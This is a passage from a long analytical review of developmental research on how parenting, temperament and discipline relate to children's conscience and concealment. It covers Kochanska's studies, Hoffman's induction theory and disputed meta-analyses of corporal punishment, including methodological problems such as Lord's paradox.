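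*Pathways to conscience* (2005) examined three ways the mother-child relationship might affect later conscience. The child might enjoy the mother's company more, obey her more willingly, or give her less need to use power. In their overview, Kochanska and Aksan report support for the first. Responsiveness in the first two years predicted enjoyment in the third year, which predicted moral conduct at about age five, even after adjustment for earlier enjoyment and conduct.

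Willing obedience might also change how a child sees himself. A boy who has often left the toys alone of his own accord may come to think of himself as good, and then act as he thinks a good boy would. This idea is close to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory.

Kochanska (2002), in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, tested this idea with 74 children. She observed their compliance and opposition between 14 and 45 months, then at 56 months interviewed them about how they saw themselves morally and measured their internalisation. The results supported the proposal that compliance shapes children's moral self-image, which in turn shapes their conduct, but only for "don'ts" and only in boys.

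Finding the link only in boys does not show that girls develop differently, because the sample was small. Suppose that half the children were boys, and that the whole chain could be treated as a single correlation of 0.3 in both sexes. A sample of 37 children of one sex would detect it only about 44 per cent of the time, so a study would find it in one sex and miss it in the other about half the time. The small sample also makes the positive result for boys less certain. Self-image and conduct were measured at the same age, so good conduct may have produced the good self-image.

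In the longest follow-up so far, *Evidence for Childhood Origins of Conscientiousness*, Kim and Kochanska began with a different group of 102 two-parent Iowa families. They observed the children's committed compliance with each parent between ages four and a half and six and a half, then asked the parents to rate the children's conscientiousness at 14. Toddlers with better self-control later obeyed more willingly, and parents rated the children who obeyed more willingly as more conscientious. In the analysis of mothers and children, this indirect link between early self-control and later conscientiousness appeared only among children whose self-control had been relatively poor.

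By then only 73 teenagers remained in the study. Their parents had also been present at the earlier sessions, and a parent who remembers an agreeable six-year-old may rate the teenager generously. Conscientiousness includes keeping promises and sticking to personal standards, but an organised, hard-working teenager may still hide a good deal from his parents.

### The same scolding in a timid child and a bold one

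To measure fearfulness, Kochanska's team showed toddlers people in odd masks and led them into a room of strange objects, where an unfamiliar woman encouraged them to do mildly alarming things, such as putting a hand into a black box. Children who were more fearful at 22 months showed more committed compliance with the ban on toys at that age (a correlation of 0.38) and at 33 months (0.39), but they were no more willing than other children to tidy up.

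This fits the theory from the buzzer experiments that anxiety helps a child hold back from a forbidden act. Anxiety can't keep a child sorting toys into boxes for ten minutes. The finding is also a reason to be cautious about the word "committed", since some of the children who seemed to observers to embrace the rule may just have been more nervous.

A second aspect of temperament is effortful control, the ability to resist doing what one most wants to do and do something else instead. The tests included waiting for a sweet under a cup, whispering, and walking slowly. Effortful control also correlated mainly with obedience to the ban, with correlations of up to 0.44.

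Kochanska's 1997 paper, *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, reported that the kind of parenting that predicts conscience also depends on the child's temperament. Among children who had been fearful as toddlers, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had a stronger conscience at four. Among fearless children, secure attachment (a child's confidence that the parent will be there when needed) and the mother's responsiveness predicted conscience. Kochanska began with 103 children aged two to three, tested 99 at four and 90 at five, and found weaker support for the pattern at five.

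Kochanska and Aksan explain this by how upset a child gets when a parent corrects him. A quiet "no" makes a timid boy uneasy enough to notice the message but not so upset that he misses it. A bold boy may hardly notice the same "no." A parent could speak more harshly to get a reaction, but by then he may be too angry to take in the rule. He needs some other reason to care about it, such as liking his mother and wanting to cooperate with her.

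In the economic model, suppose a father's scolding is four times as unpleasant for a timid boy (c = 4) as for his bold sister (c = 1). If the gain from misbehaving is g = 1 and the chance of discovery is p = 0.5, the boy expects to lose 1 by misbehaving and stops, while his sister expects to gain 0.5 and carries on. If the father makes his scolding four times as harsh for both, she stops too, but the boy now has a stronger reason to hide what he does. If lying cuts the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.1, a successful habit of lying is worth 6.4 to him, up from 1.6.

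An average over all children can therefore mislead. If gentle discipline had a correlation of 0.4 with conscience in the fearful half of a sample and none in the fearless half, the correlation in the whole sample would be about 0.2, which describes neither half. Harsh punishment might likewise have stronger effects on lying in some children than the weak average links suggest, although Kochanska's studies didn't measure lying.

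She found that a good relationship predicted a better conscience in fearless children, but gentler discipline did not. Her results do not suggest that harsh punishment works on these children.

Differences between groups this small are hard to establish: if Kochanska's 99 four-year-olds were split evenly by temperament, the correlations in the two halves would have to differ by about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Kochanska and Aksan report that the pattern recurred at several ages and with several measures of conscience. It also appeared when the researchers measured fearfulness by changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, which don't depend on an observer's judgement. But these replications come from the same research programme, so an independent test with several hundred children would be stronger evidence.

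### Do easy children make gentle parents?

A child who tidies up cheerfully gives his mother little reason to raise her voice. Kochanska and colleagues scored both the child's behaviour and the mother's at all four ages, so the Iowa data allow a rough check on which came first. The score for a mother's use of power covered firm handling and taking toys away as well as threats and slaps, so it didn't measure corporal punishment separately.

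A child's committed compliance at one age had an average correlation of −0.22 with the mother's use of power at a later age, across the six possible pairings of ages. The average correlation between the mother's use of power and the child's later committed compliance was −0.08. In the strongest single correlation (−0.45), children who obeyed more willingly at 22 months tended to have mothers who used less power at 45 months. If either direction of influence dominated, it was apparently from child to mother, but this comparison is rough because it doesn't adjust for how each of them had behaved earlier.

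Children differ in self-restraint before they have had much discipline that could explain it. Kochanska, in *Children's Emerging Regulation of Conduct*, found that babies who showed more restraint at 8 to 10 months showed more committed compliance at 13 to 15 months. Among older children, *Antecedents and Consequences of Child Externalizing Problems* found that disobedience during play and clean-up tasks followed from parents' behaviour and also predicted it.

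Kochanska and Aksan found in two samples that children whose mothers used more power behaved less well when alone, even after adjusting for the children's defiance. In the 2001 study, by contrast, the mother's use of power did not help predict children's behavior once the researchers accounted for their compliance. Her use of power might have no effect of its own, or it might affect behavior by making children less willing to obey.

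Genes could produce the same correlations even if neither mother nor child influenced the other. A patient mother may speak gently to her son and also pass on a tendency to be patient. He would then obey willingly even if her gentleness had no effect. Studying adopted children, or comparing identical and fraternal twins, could help separate these possibilities, but the parents in Kochanska's main samples were raising their biological children. *Maternal Psychological Problems During Pregnancy and Child Externalizing Problems* combined a short version of her "don't" task with genetic risk scores for aggression. These scores capture only part of what children inherit, so adjusting for them would reduce the problem but not remove it.

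The families in the 2001 study were also unusually similar. All were intact and had volunteered, and 97 per cent of the mothers were white, though incomes and education varied. Other researchers have studied different families. In *Toddlers' self-regulated compliance to mothers, caregivers, and fathers*, Feldman observed 90 toddlers and found that those who obeyed one adult willingly tended to obey the others willingly too. Adults who were warm while exercising control had toddlers who obeyed more willingly. In Germany, Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013) found in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* that more securely attached children had better self-control and had internalised rules more fully. But mothers reported both attachment and internalisation, so a mother's general view of her child could have affected both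 measures.

### Trying to change the relationship

Kochanska's team tested whether responsiveness matters by trying to increase it in some families and seeing whether the children changed. The study involved 186 low-income mothers and their toddlers, who were two and a half on average. It compared child-oriented play, in which the mother follows the child's lead, with playing as usual (Brock, Kochanska and colleagues, 2015). The aim was to make children obey more willingly and oppose their mothers less when a mother forbade something.

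The results offer some support for the theory. In *Promoting Toddlers' Positive Social-Emotional Outcomes in Low-Income Families*, Kochanska, Kim and colleagues found that toddlers who received a higher dose of child-oriented play later cooperated more, even after the researchers adjusted for the toddlers' earlier scores. Time spent in daily play made no difference, which suggests that the kind of play mattered more than the attention.

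But the experimenters didn't decide how much child-oriented play each child received. Married mothers and those with fewer children provided more, and they may also have had more help and more patience when a toddler misbehaved. The link between the amount of play and cooperation is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, and is weaker evidence than a difference between the two groups would be. Brock and colleagues found that the programme's effect depended on how satisfied the mothers were with their lives, so a method that helps one family may do little for another.

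## Parents who explain and parents who use power

*Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), by Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein, is the best-known evidence that explanations help children internalise rules and that parents' use of power hinders this. Toddlers show whether they accept a rule mainly by what they do, but a twelve-year-old can also say how a person ought to feel after breaking one. Hoffman and Saltzstein used such answers to compare kinds of discipline.

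### Seventh-graders in Detroit

Hoffman and Saltzstein studied several hundred seventh-graders in the Detroit area. Weigel (1974) describes their questionnaire in *The Association of Parent/Child-Rearing Practices with Children's Reports of Shame and Guilt*. Parents had to imagine that their child had put off doing as he was told, carelessly destroyed something valuable, talked back, or done badly at school. For each situation, they marked how often they used each of 10 to 14 listed responses and picked the three they used most.

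The researchers used these choices to score parents on power assertion, induction and love withdrawal. In love withdrawal, a parent shows anger or disapproval without force, for example by ignoring the child or threatening to leave. Hoffman thought that this could be harder on a small child than a slap, because a slap is soon over and the child can't tell when a parent's silence will end. *Discipline and Punishment in Child Development* (2022), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Parenting*, still describes the same three types.

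The researchers measured moral development in several ways. To measure guilt, they had children complete stories about a child their own age who had done something wrong. To measure internal moral judgement, they asked children why a misdeed was wrong, and gave a higher score for a moral reason than for a mention of getting caught. Teachers reported whether a child who was caught accepted responsibility or blamed somebody else, and mothers reported whether the child confessed.

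Confession is the measure most closely related to hiding misbehavior, but if a boy hides it well, his mother may say he has little to confess.

In middle-class families, children tended to score lower on these measures if their mothers often used power and higher if their mothers often explained. Love withdrawal had few links with moral development. Fathers' discipline had few links of any kind, and in lower-class families the pattern for mothers was largely absent. Hoffman's 1970 review of the wider research, as Weigel summarises it, found that mothers' use of power was more consistently linked with weak moral development than explaining was with strong moral development.

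The failure in lower-class families is a problem for a general theory of how children come to accept rules, since the process shouldn't depend on a father's occupation. Perhaps the questionnaire suited middle-class parents better, or other adults had more influence on the lower-class children.

A child who expresses strong guilt in a story may still misbehave. *The Effect of Morality Content Stories on the Young Child's Responses* (Stegall, 1978) cites a 1961 study by Roger Burton, Eleanor Maccoby and Wesley Allinsmith in which children who resisted temptation scored lower on other measures of conscience.

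### A second attempt in Michigan

Weigel gave a longer version of the questionnaire to the parents of 107 sixth- and seventh-graders in Michigan, after sending out about 1,000 envelopes. She expected love withdrawal to produce shame rather than guilt. She describes guilt as a feeling about a particular act, which a person can relieve by confessing or making amends, whereas shame is about the whole self and confessing doesn't relieve it. If she was right, parents who use the silent treatment would give their children a reason to hide their mistakes.

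Her results did not support this. Among middle-class children, no kind of discipline was associated with more embarrassment, her measure of shame, and mothers' explanations had no significant link with guilt. Among lower-class boys, mothers' explanations were associated with more guilt, the reverse of the class pattern in Detroit. But there were only 15 of these boys, and with so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be significant.

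Weigel compared three kinds of discipline by each parent with two measures in four groups of children, which gave 48 correlations. Five were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. But her groups were too small to rule out a modest link. With 49 middle-class girls, she would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 almost half the time.

### How an explanation becomes the child's own thought

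Hoffman's theory concerns discipline encounters, in which a parent tries to change what a child is doing against the child's will. Hoffman (2000) argues in *From Discipline to Internalization* that these encounters matter partly because they are so frequent. In his study of preschoolers, parents made two or three attempts in an average encounter (17 in one case), and the children complied in more than 80 per cent of encounters.

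Suppose a boy is dragging a dog by its leash, and his mother tells him that pulling like that can hurt the dog's neck. He wants her to think well of him, so her disapproval makes him a little uneasy, and that makes him stop and listen. He may ignore her if she says it too casually, but if she screams at him, he will probably be too busy thinking about how angry she is and what she will do next to think about the dog.

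If he is listening, the explanation directs his attention to the dog's pain. Hoffman thought that even young children feel some distress at another's distress. The boy also learns that he caused the pain, and that knowledge combines with his distress to make him feel guilty. After many such encounters, he remembers what he learned about hurting others but forgets who told him and when. The next time he is tempted to yank the leash, the idea comes to him as his own thought and he feels some of the guilt, whether or not his mother is in the room.

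Power assertion also interferes with this by letting the child blame his parent instead of himself. According to Weigel's summary of Hoffman's 1970 review, it makes the child hostile, shows him how to express hostility and gives him a target that seems to deserve it.

In the economic model, lying can't reduce this guilt, whereas a child who has only been threatened can avoid punishment entirely by not getting caught.

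### Hearing the message and accepting it

In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, Grusec and Goodnow (1994) argued the contrast between reasoning and power was too simple. They proposed that a child must first perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it.

A child is more likely to perceive a parent's message accurately if it is clear, consistent and suited to his understanding, and if he is paying attention. He is more likely to accept it if he thinks the parent's response fits the offence, if he wants to go along with the parent, and if the rule comes to feel like his own idea. A firm voice can help him perceive the message by showing that the matter is important, but it can make him less likely to accept it if he feels bullied.

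The figures below are invented, but they show how the two steps combine.

| How the parent responds | Child understands the message | Child accepts it, once understood | Child does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains in passing | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Explains firmly | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Explains while shouting and slapping | 90% | 30% | 27% |

Here the firm explanation works best, even though the child accepts it less readily than the gentle one. Explaining in passing fails more often than it succeeds because the child often doesn't know what the rule is. Slapping also fails more often than it succeeds, because the child knows exactly what his parents object to but doesn't agree with them. He would need that same knowledge to hide his misbehavior.

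The revision might explain why Hoffman and Saltzstein's results varied with class and parent. Children who are used to strict fathers may not think a father's threat is unfair, and may accept the message behind it. This is speculative, and if the same threat can help or harm depending on how the child sees it, the theory is hard to refute unless researchers measure the child's view.

In her commentary *Beyond Cognition* (1994), Grazyna Kochanska suggested that the model best suited older children and teenagers, and that research on younger children should look at other processes, such as their sensitivity to broken standards. Grusec and Goodnow replied in *Summing-Up and Looking to the Future* that their model gave feelings as much weight as thoughts and certainly applied to preschoolers.

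### Does empathy carry the effect?

Julia Krevans and John Gibbs tested Hoffman's theory in *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline* (1996), with 78 sixth- and seventh-graders and their mothers. Children whose parents relied more on induction showed more empathy, and children with more empathy were more helpful and considerate. After the researchers accounted for empathy, little of the link between induction and helpfulness remained, as the theory predicts.

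Krevans and Gibbs also found that expressions of disappointment seemed to matter more than other parts of induction. A parent who says "I expected better of you" is appealing to the child's standards, but may also be withdrawing a little affection. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so the results could instead mean that empathic children are easier to reason with. They measured helpfulness, and a helpful child may still lie about breaking a window.

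Stegall read 27 first-graders a story a day for five days about the harm that misdeeds do to others, while 27 classmates heard stories without a moral. Each child then chose endings for four stories in which a child had done something wrong that nobody else knew about. Boys who had heard the moral stories chose endings with more guilt than the comparison boys did, but the girls showed no significant effect. Stegall traced the difference mainly to the comparison boys' very low guilt scores, so the moral stories may have had less effect than the difference suggests. The children could also have learned which ending a storyteller would like, and the study did not test whether they behaved differently.

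The best recent evidence comes from trials that teach parents a whole style of discipline. In *A Brief Home-Based Parenting Intervention to Reduce Behavior Problems in Young Children* (2021), Christine O'Farrelly and colleagues randomly assigned 300 British families with difficult one- and two-year-olds to six home visits or to usual care. The visitors filmed parents with their children and used the film to coach the parents to respond sensitively and set limits calmly, with explanations and distraction. Five months later, behaviour problems were 0.20 standard deviations lower in the coached families (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.40). With a difference of that size, the average child in a coached family would behave better than about 58 per cent of children in the usual-care families.

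This result is small, but random assignment makes it much better evidence of cause than the Detroit correlations. We can't tell how much the explanations contributed, because the visitors taught several things at once. The main measure also came from interviews with parents, who knew whether they had been coached.

### Do difficult children get more threats?

Parents may explain more to children who listen. Suppose two mothers always explain first and threaten only if that fails. One mother's son heeds 80 of 100 explanations and the other's heeds 30, so the first mother makes 20 threats and the second makes 70. A researcher would find that the boy who got more threats had internalised less, even though both mothers follow the same rule. Hoffman's preschoolers typically needed two or three attempts, so this kind of escalation could be common.

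Hoffman replied to such objections in *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of parent-child interaction* (1975). He argued that parents constrain children far more than children constrain parents. A trait such as internalisation, which probably grows out of complying, is therefore more likely to result from discipline than to cause it. The high rate of compliance among the preschoolers he studied fits this argument. But a child who nearly always complies in the end can still shape his mother's methods, because he affects how hard she has to try. In Kochanska's Iowa data, toddlers' willing obedience predicted their mothers' later use of power better than the reverse.

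Explanation is also hard to separate from power. *Maternal Power Assertion in Discipline and Moral Discourse Contexts* (2003) reports observations of mothers and their children as the children grew from 14 to 56 months old. Mothers who used more power when their child was misbehaving also tended to use more when they later talked with the child about past misbehavior. An explanation from such a mother might feel to the child much like another telling-off.

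Researchers can't always tell the categories apart either. Weigel had two judges sort the responses on the questionnaire, and they agreed on only 75 per cent. Their final sorting differed from Hoffman and Saltzstein's on 27 per cent. The judges also found that 19 of the 60 responses in her longer version shamed the child, for example by ridicule, and about seven of those had counted as induction. Some of the parents who scored high on explaining may therefore have been shaming their children.

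Combining explanation with punishment may even work better than explanation alone. In *Punishment Enhances Reasoning's Effectiveness as a Disciplinary Response to Toddlers* (1998), Robert Larzelere and colleagues asked mothers of two- and three-year-olds to keep diaries of misbehaviour and what they did about it. Reasoning was more effective over the following 20 months when mothers sometimes backed it with a non-physical penalty. The mothers chose their own methods, so this is also a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any use of power spoils an explanation. Parke's experiment with the buzzer also suggests that explanation can work alongside punishment, since a reason reduced touching among boys who had all been punished.

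### Time-outs in parenting trials

Hoffman's categories fit badly with the treatment of disruptive children. Many parenting programmes teach time-out, in which a child who disobeys spends a few minutes on a chair or in a dull room without attention. By Hoffman's definitions, isolating a child is love withdrawal and taking away a privilege is power assertion, so his findings suggest that neither would do much good.

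In *Effects of Two Types of Response-Contingent Time-Out on Compliance and Oppositional Behavior of Children* (1975), Mary Scarboro and Rex Forehand tested time-out with 24 mothers and their five-year-olds. For time-out, some mothers left the room and others stayed but ignored the child. Both methods increased obedience compared with a group that did not use time-out. In *A Meta-analytic Review of Components Associated with Parent Training Program Effectiveness* (2008), Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues combined 77 evaluations of parenting programmes. Programmes tended to have larger effects if they taught time-out and consistency, and also if they taught parents to enjoy time with their children and talk with them about feelings. The programmes differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about time-out than the small experiment.

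Hoffman's objection to love withdrawal may not apply to time-out, because the child knows how long it will last and what it is for. Time-out is also usually too mild to frighten him. It is compatible with Grusec and Goodnow's model too, since a child can understand it clearly and think it fair. The claim that punishment itself is the problem therefore goes too far. The evidence against harsh, unpredictable or unexplained discipline is stronger, though much of it is correlational.

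Under the economic model, a mild penalty that nearly always follows misbehaviour might be better than a harsh one that seldom does, because it gives a child less reason to lie. Let the gain from misbehaving be g = 1, as before. A time-out with c = 1.5 that follows eight offences in ten has an expected penalty of 1.2, and so does a beating with c = 12 that follows one offence in ten. Either would deter a child who weighs the expected penalty against the gain. But suppose he has misbehaved anyway, his mother asks him outright, and she has a one-in-ten chance of finding out if he denies it. Lying instead of confessing then reduces his expected penalty by 1.35 if the punishment is a time-out and by 10.8 if it is a beating.

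No trial described here tested that prediction. They measured obedience in front of a parent or misbehaviour that a parent noticed.

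## Corporal punishment and the dispute over cause and effect

Corporal punishment means hitting a child as discipline, for example by spanking, slapping or caning. It is the form of power assertion that psychologists have argued about most. *Physical punishment of children* (Heilmann, Holland and colleagues, 2026) cites a Unicef estimate that more than a billion of the world's 2.4 billion children are disciplined this way each year.

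Several teams have combined the research in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give larger studies more weight. The teams broadly agree that children whose parents hit them tend to behave worse than other children, but they disagree about how much of the difference the hitting causes.

### Quick obedience and lasting obedience

In *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences*, Gershoff (2002) combined 88 studies covering 36,309 participants. She reported each result as d, the difference, measured in standard deviations, between children who experienced more corporal punishment and those who experienced less or none. The table gives five of her 11 outcomes.

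| Outcome | Studies | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate compliance | 5 | 170 | +1.13 |
| Moral internalisation | 15 | 2,285 | −0.33 |
| Aggression in childhood | 27 | 12,326 | +0.36 |
| Delinquent and antisocial behaviour in childhood | 13 | 7,016 | +0.42 |
| Quality of the relationship with the parent | 13 | 2,216 | −0.58 |

The first two rows suggest that smacking makes a child obey at once but does not help him accept the rule, and may make him less likely to accept it. The evidence for both results is weaker than it looks.

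The result for immediate compliance comes from five small studies with conflicting findings. Their effects were 3.39, 1.47, 0.80, −0.01 and −0.25, and the largest was an experiment with 80 boys whose average age was 15. Gershoff's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 1.41, but if the true effect differs between settings, as these figures suggest, the interval widens to roughly 0 to 2. She also urged caution because the effects varied.

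The result for internalisation is more consistent, since 13 of the 15 studies found an effect in the same direction. A d of −0.33 means that the average child in the more punished group scored lower than about 63 per cent of those in the less punished group. But Gershoff defined internalisation broadly, counting guilt, making amends and any obedience that researchers measured some time after the punishment, including obedience to a parent who was present. So a child who behaves only when his mother is watching could score well on some of these measures.

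At least three of the 15 studies tested whether people broke a rule when they thought nobody was watching. Roger Burton, Eleanor Maccoby and Wesley Allinsmith left 76 four-year-olds alone with a game that was tempting to cheat at (d = −0.62). Donald MacKinnon left 93 young men with answers they were not supposed to look at, and asked how their parents had punished them (−0.30). Robert Grinder used mothers' accounts of how they had disciplined 140 children at age five, and tested years later whether the children cheated at a shooting game (+0.15). The three effects average around −0.1, which could easily be chance. These studies are the most direct evidence in Gershoff's review on whether punished children stop misbehaving, and they show no clear link in either direction.

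Another of the 15 deals partly with concealment. Robert Sears, Maccoby and Harry Levin interviewed mothers of five-year-olds in the 1950s and rated each child's conscience partly by whether the child admitted misbehaving or hid it. Corporal punishment was associated with a weaker conscience (−0.41), but the same mother described both.

### Later syntheses, and what they left out

Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor published a new meta-analysis in 2016, limited to spanking and similar hitting without objects. Baker reports in *Child Corporal Punishment* that it covered 75 studies and about 160,000 children. Spanked children did significantly worse on 13 of 17 outcomes, including moral internalisation, and significantly better on none. The new analysis did not find the earlier advantage in immediate obedience. Gershoff says in UT Austin's *Risks of Harm from Spanking Confirmed by Researchers*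 (2016) that spanking was not associated with more immediate or long-term compliance.

Ferguson (2013), in *Spanking, corporal punishment and negative long-term outcomes*, limited his meta-analysis to 45 longitudinal studies, which follow the same children over time. He looked at externalising problems such as aggression and rule-breaking, internalising problems such as anxiety and depression, and performance on cognitive tests.

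In a 2021 review in *The Lancet*, Anja Heilmann and colleagues described the pattern of results across 69 longitudinal studies without calculating an average effect. They concluded that physical punishment predicts worsening behaviour and does not predict any improvement.

The newest large synthesis, by Jorge Cuartas and colleagues (2025), covers 92 low- and middle-income countries. ScienceBlog's *Global Study Reveals Physical Punishment Harms Children's Development Worldwide* reports that physical punishment was associated with worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes and better results on none. It puts the number of studies at 195, though Heilmann, Cuartas and their colleagues have since put it at 189.

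| Synthesis | Studies | Main result | Internalisation or lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershoff, 2002 | 88 | Worse on 10 of 11 outcomes | 15 studies of internalisation |
| Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor, 2016 | 75 | Significantly worse on 13 of 17 outcomes | A small group of studies of internalisation |
| Ferguson, 2013 | 45 | Slightly more behaviour problems | Neither was an outcome |
| Heilmann and colleagues, 2021 | 69 | Behaviour worsens; no average calculated | Neither among the main conclusions |
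| Cuartas and colleagues, 2025 | 189 | Worse on 16 of 19 outcomes | Neither among the outcomes its authors emphasise |

None of the five treated lying as a separate outcome, though some of the underlying studies included questions about it. A scale of antisocial behaviour that American researchers often use has six questions for mothers, including whether the child cheats or tells lies. A boy who lied well enough to fool his mother would score better on that question, and he might score better on others if he hid the toys he broke. Such concealment would make hitting look less harmful, or more effective, than it is.

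### The case against a causal reading

The best-known critics of these conclusions are Diana Baumrind, Robert Larzelere and Philip Cowan, who replied to Gershoff in 2002. In UNMC's *Dr. Larzelere featured in spanking stories* (2002), Larzelere complains that Gershoff found spanking guilty by association. She had said herself that correlations could not identify corporal punishment as the cause, except in the case of immediate compliance.

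Difficult children may get hit more because of their behaviour. *Associations of parenting dimensions and styles with externalizing problems of children* (2017), which drew on 1,435 studies, found that harsh control predicted later behaviour problems and that behaviour problems also predicted later harsh control. The Singaporean study of lying and harsh punishment found the same two-way pattern.

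The parents' circumstances are another possible cause of the misbehavior. According to the WHO, children are more likely to experience corporal punishment if their parents are depressed or struggle with alcohol or drugs, and poverty adds to the risk. Any of these could make a child behave badly even if nobody hit him.

Critics also object that researchers have mixed ordinary spanking with something close to abuse. Gershoff excluded studies that knowingly included acts likely to cause serious injury, but 16 per cent of the studies she kept included hitting with an object. Ferguson points out that many researchers ask parents how often they "spank" without defining the word. Even when the definition is narrow, parents who spank may also do worse things that the study doesn't record.

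Gershoff and her colleagues have a reasonable answer to this. Their 2016 analysis left out hitting with objects and still found links between spanking and bad outcomes. The Conversation's *Hard evidence* reports that the link was two-thirds the size of the one for physical abuse. *Associations between Lifetime Spanking/Slapping and Adolescent Physical and Mental Health* (Fortier, Stewart-Tufescu and colleagues, 2021) found that spanking and slapping were still linked with teenagers' problems after accounting for maltreatment. In HealthDay's *Spanking's Cons Appear to Outweigh Pros*, Gershoff adds that severe punishment is too common to set aside: in a 1995 poll, 28 per cent of parents with children aged 5 to 12 had at some point used an object such as a brush or belt. This is a good argument about what happens when a society approves of hitting children, but it doesn't establish whether one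 open-handed smack does harm.

The third objection is that the links shrink when researchers take earlier behaviour into account. Ferguson made this adjustment in his analyses of externalising problems and of other kinds of discipline. His figures are correlations.

| Discipline | Link with later behaviour problems | After adjusting for earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
| Spanking | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Corporal punishment in a broader sense | 0.18 | 0.08 |
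| Yelling and insults | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Arbitrary or inconsistent discipline | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Reasoning, supervision and redirection | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The result in the last row is not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the differences in children's behaviour, and Ferguson calls effects of that size trivial.

Larzelere, Cox and Smith (2010), in *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking?*, found 14 longitudinal studies of children under 13 that adjusted for earlier behaviour. Half of the studies combined spanking with more severe acts such as shaking. In the other half, the significant harmful effects were between 0.05 and 0.07.

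The same paper supports the critics' fourth objection, and I think their most interesting, that other penalties show the same correlations. Larzelere, Cox and Smith applied the method behind the strongest evidence against spanking to other responses to misbehaviour. In Ferguson's summary, spanking looked little different from grounding or even psychotherapy.

Psychotherapy is probably linked to antisocial behaviour because parents seek it for children whose behaviour is bad and getting worse, and adjusting for earlier behaviour doesn't fully remove this difference. Few people believe that the therapy itself makes children antisocial. If the method makes therapy look harmful when it isn't, it could do the same for spanking.

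But finding the same correlation for spanking, yelling and grounding doesn't show that spanking is harmless, because all three might do some harm. Parents also often reason with a child in response to misbehaviour, yet reasoning did not look harmful in Ferguson's data. That comparison isn't conclusive either, because he could not separate parents who reasoned in response to trouble from those who did it all the time.

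### One set of scores, two conclusions

Much of the dispute is now about how to account for children's earlier behaviour. Two similar methods can give opposite answers. One compares spanked and unspanked children who started with the same score for behaviour problems. The other compares how much each group's score changed.

Suppose that spanking has no effect, and that at age five, spanked children average 60 on a scale of behaviour problems while other children average 40. Sixteen points of this gap are lasting, because the spanked children are more difficult or their homes are more stressful. The other four points come from a bad patch that led their parents to start spanking and is over by age six.

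Suppose also that about half the gap between a child's score and his group's average carries over to the next year. A child who scores 10 points above his group's average at five will then, on average, be 5 points above it at six.

| | Average at five | Average at six | Change | Expected score at six for a child who scored 50 at five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanked | 60 | 56 | −4 | 51 |
| Not spanked | 40 | 40 | 0 | 45 |

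Spanking has no effect on behaviour in this example. A spanked child who scored 50 at five was behaving unusually well for his group that year, so his score later rises towards the group's average. An unspanked child who scored 50 was behaving unusually badly for his group, so his score later falls. A researcher who compares these two children's later scores will conclude that spanking adds 6 points of bad behaviour, while one who compares the changes will conclude that it removes 4.

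If G is the gap between the groups at the start, H is the later gap, and k is the share of an unusual score that carries over, the first method gives H − kG and the second gives H − G. These results have opposite signs whenever H lies between kG and G, as in the example, where 16 is between 10 and 20. Statisticians call this disagreement Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967.

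Researchers can't tell from the scores which method is more accurate. The same table would result if the lasting gap were 13 points and spanking added 3, or if the lasting gap were 18 and spanking removed 2. To choose between these, they would need to know how much parents spank because of a lasting difficulty and how much because of a temporary one.

PsyPost's *Does spanking harm child development?* describes a recent meta-analysis of longitudinal studies of children between 18 months and 11 years old. After adjusting for earlier behaviour, the researchers found that spanking appeared to do slight harm, accounting for 0.64 per cent of the differences in externalising problems. It appeared to do slight good when they used change scores instead.

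Larzelere has argued since at least 2018 that adjustment is biased against anything people do to correct a problem, from spanking to therapy. The example shows how that could happen, but it also shows that change scores can be biased in favour of such actions, because parents tend to act when things are at their worst and would often have seen an improvement anyway. The slight benefit is therefore no better evidence than the slight harm. Together, the two results suggest that ordinary spanking has a small average effect on behaviour problems.

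### Matched children, twins and countries

Gershoff, Kierra Sattler and Arya Ansari tried to make the comparison fairer in 2018, using data on 12,112 American children. They matched children whose parents had spanked them by age five with unspanked children who had similar family backgrounds and earlier behaviour problems. At ages six and eight, the spanked children's behaviour had worsened relative to that of the unspanked children.

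Matching children on many characteristics improves on a raw correlation because it can remove differences in, for example, income or the mother's age. But it can remove only measured differences, and it shares the weakness of the first method in the example. A spanked child and an unspanked child who both scored 50 at age five would look like a good match even if one was having a good year and the other a bad one. Matching on several characteristics that predict a child's usual behaviour would reduce this problem, since the two children would then be more likely to have the same long-run average.

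Critics of such studies also object to the comparison group. A parent whose son has just kicked the dog is choosing between a smack and another response, such as time-out, but many of the unspanked children in a matched sample have parents who rarely faced such a choice. Comparing spanking with another penalty for the same offence would be more useful to parents.

Twin studies can rule out some other explanations. Identical twins have practically the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, so if the twin whose parents hit him more also behaves worse, neither inherited temperament nor family poverty can explain the difference. In 2021, Alexandra Burt and colleagues found this pattern for harsh parenting, including corporal punishment. Heilmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the harm is causal.

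Finding that the identical twin who is punished more harshly also misbehaves more is good evidence against a purely genetic explanation, but weaker evidence about whether the punishment or the misbehaviour came first. One twin may have a worse teacher or rougher friends, start to misbehave, and then get hit more. His parents' harshness would then be the result of his behaviour.

An earlier British study of 1,116 pairs of twins, published by Sara Jaffee and colleagues in 2004, gives the critics some support. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in how much corporal punishment they received, which suggests that partly inherited traits in the children influenced how their parents treated them. Much the same genetic influences affected the children's antisocial behaviour. The children's genes made little difference to whether they were physically maltreated, so abuse seems to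 depend far more on the adult. The two twin studies are compatible, because a child's misbehaviour can lead a parent to smack, and smacking can also make the misbehaviour worse.

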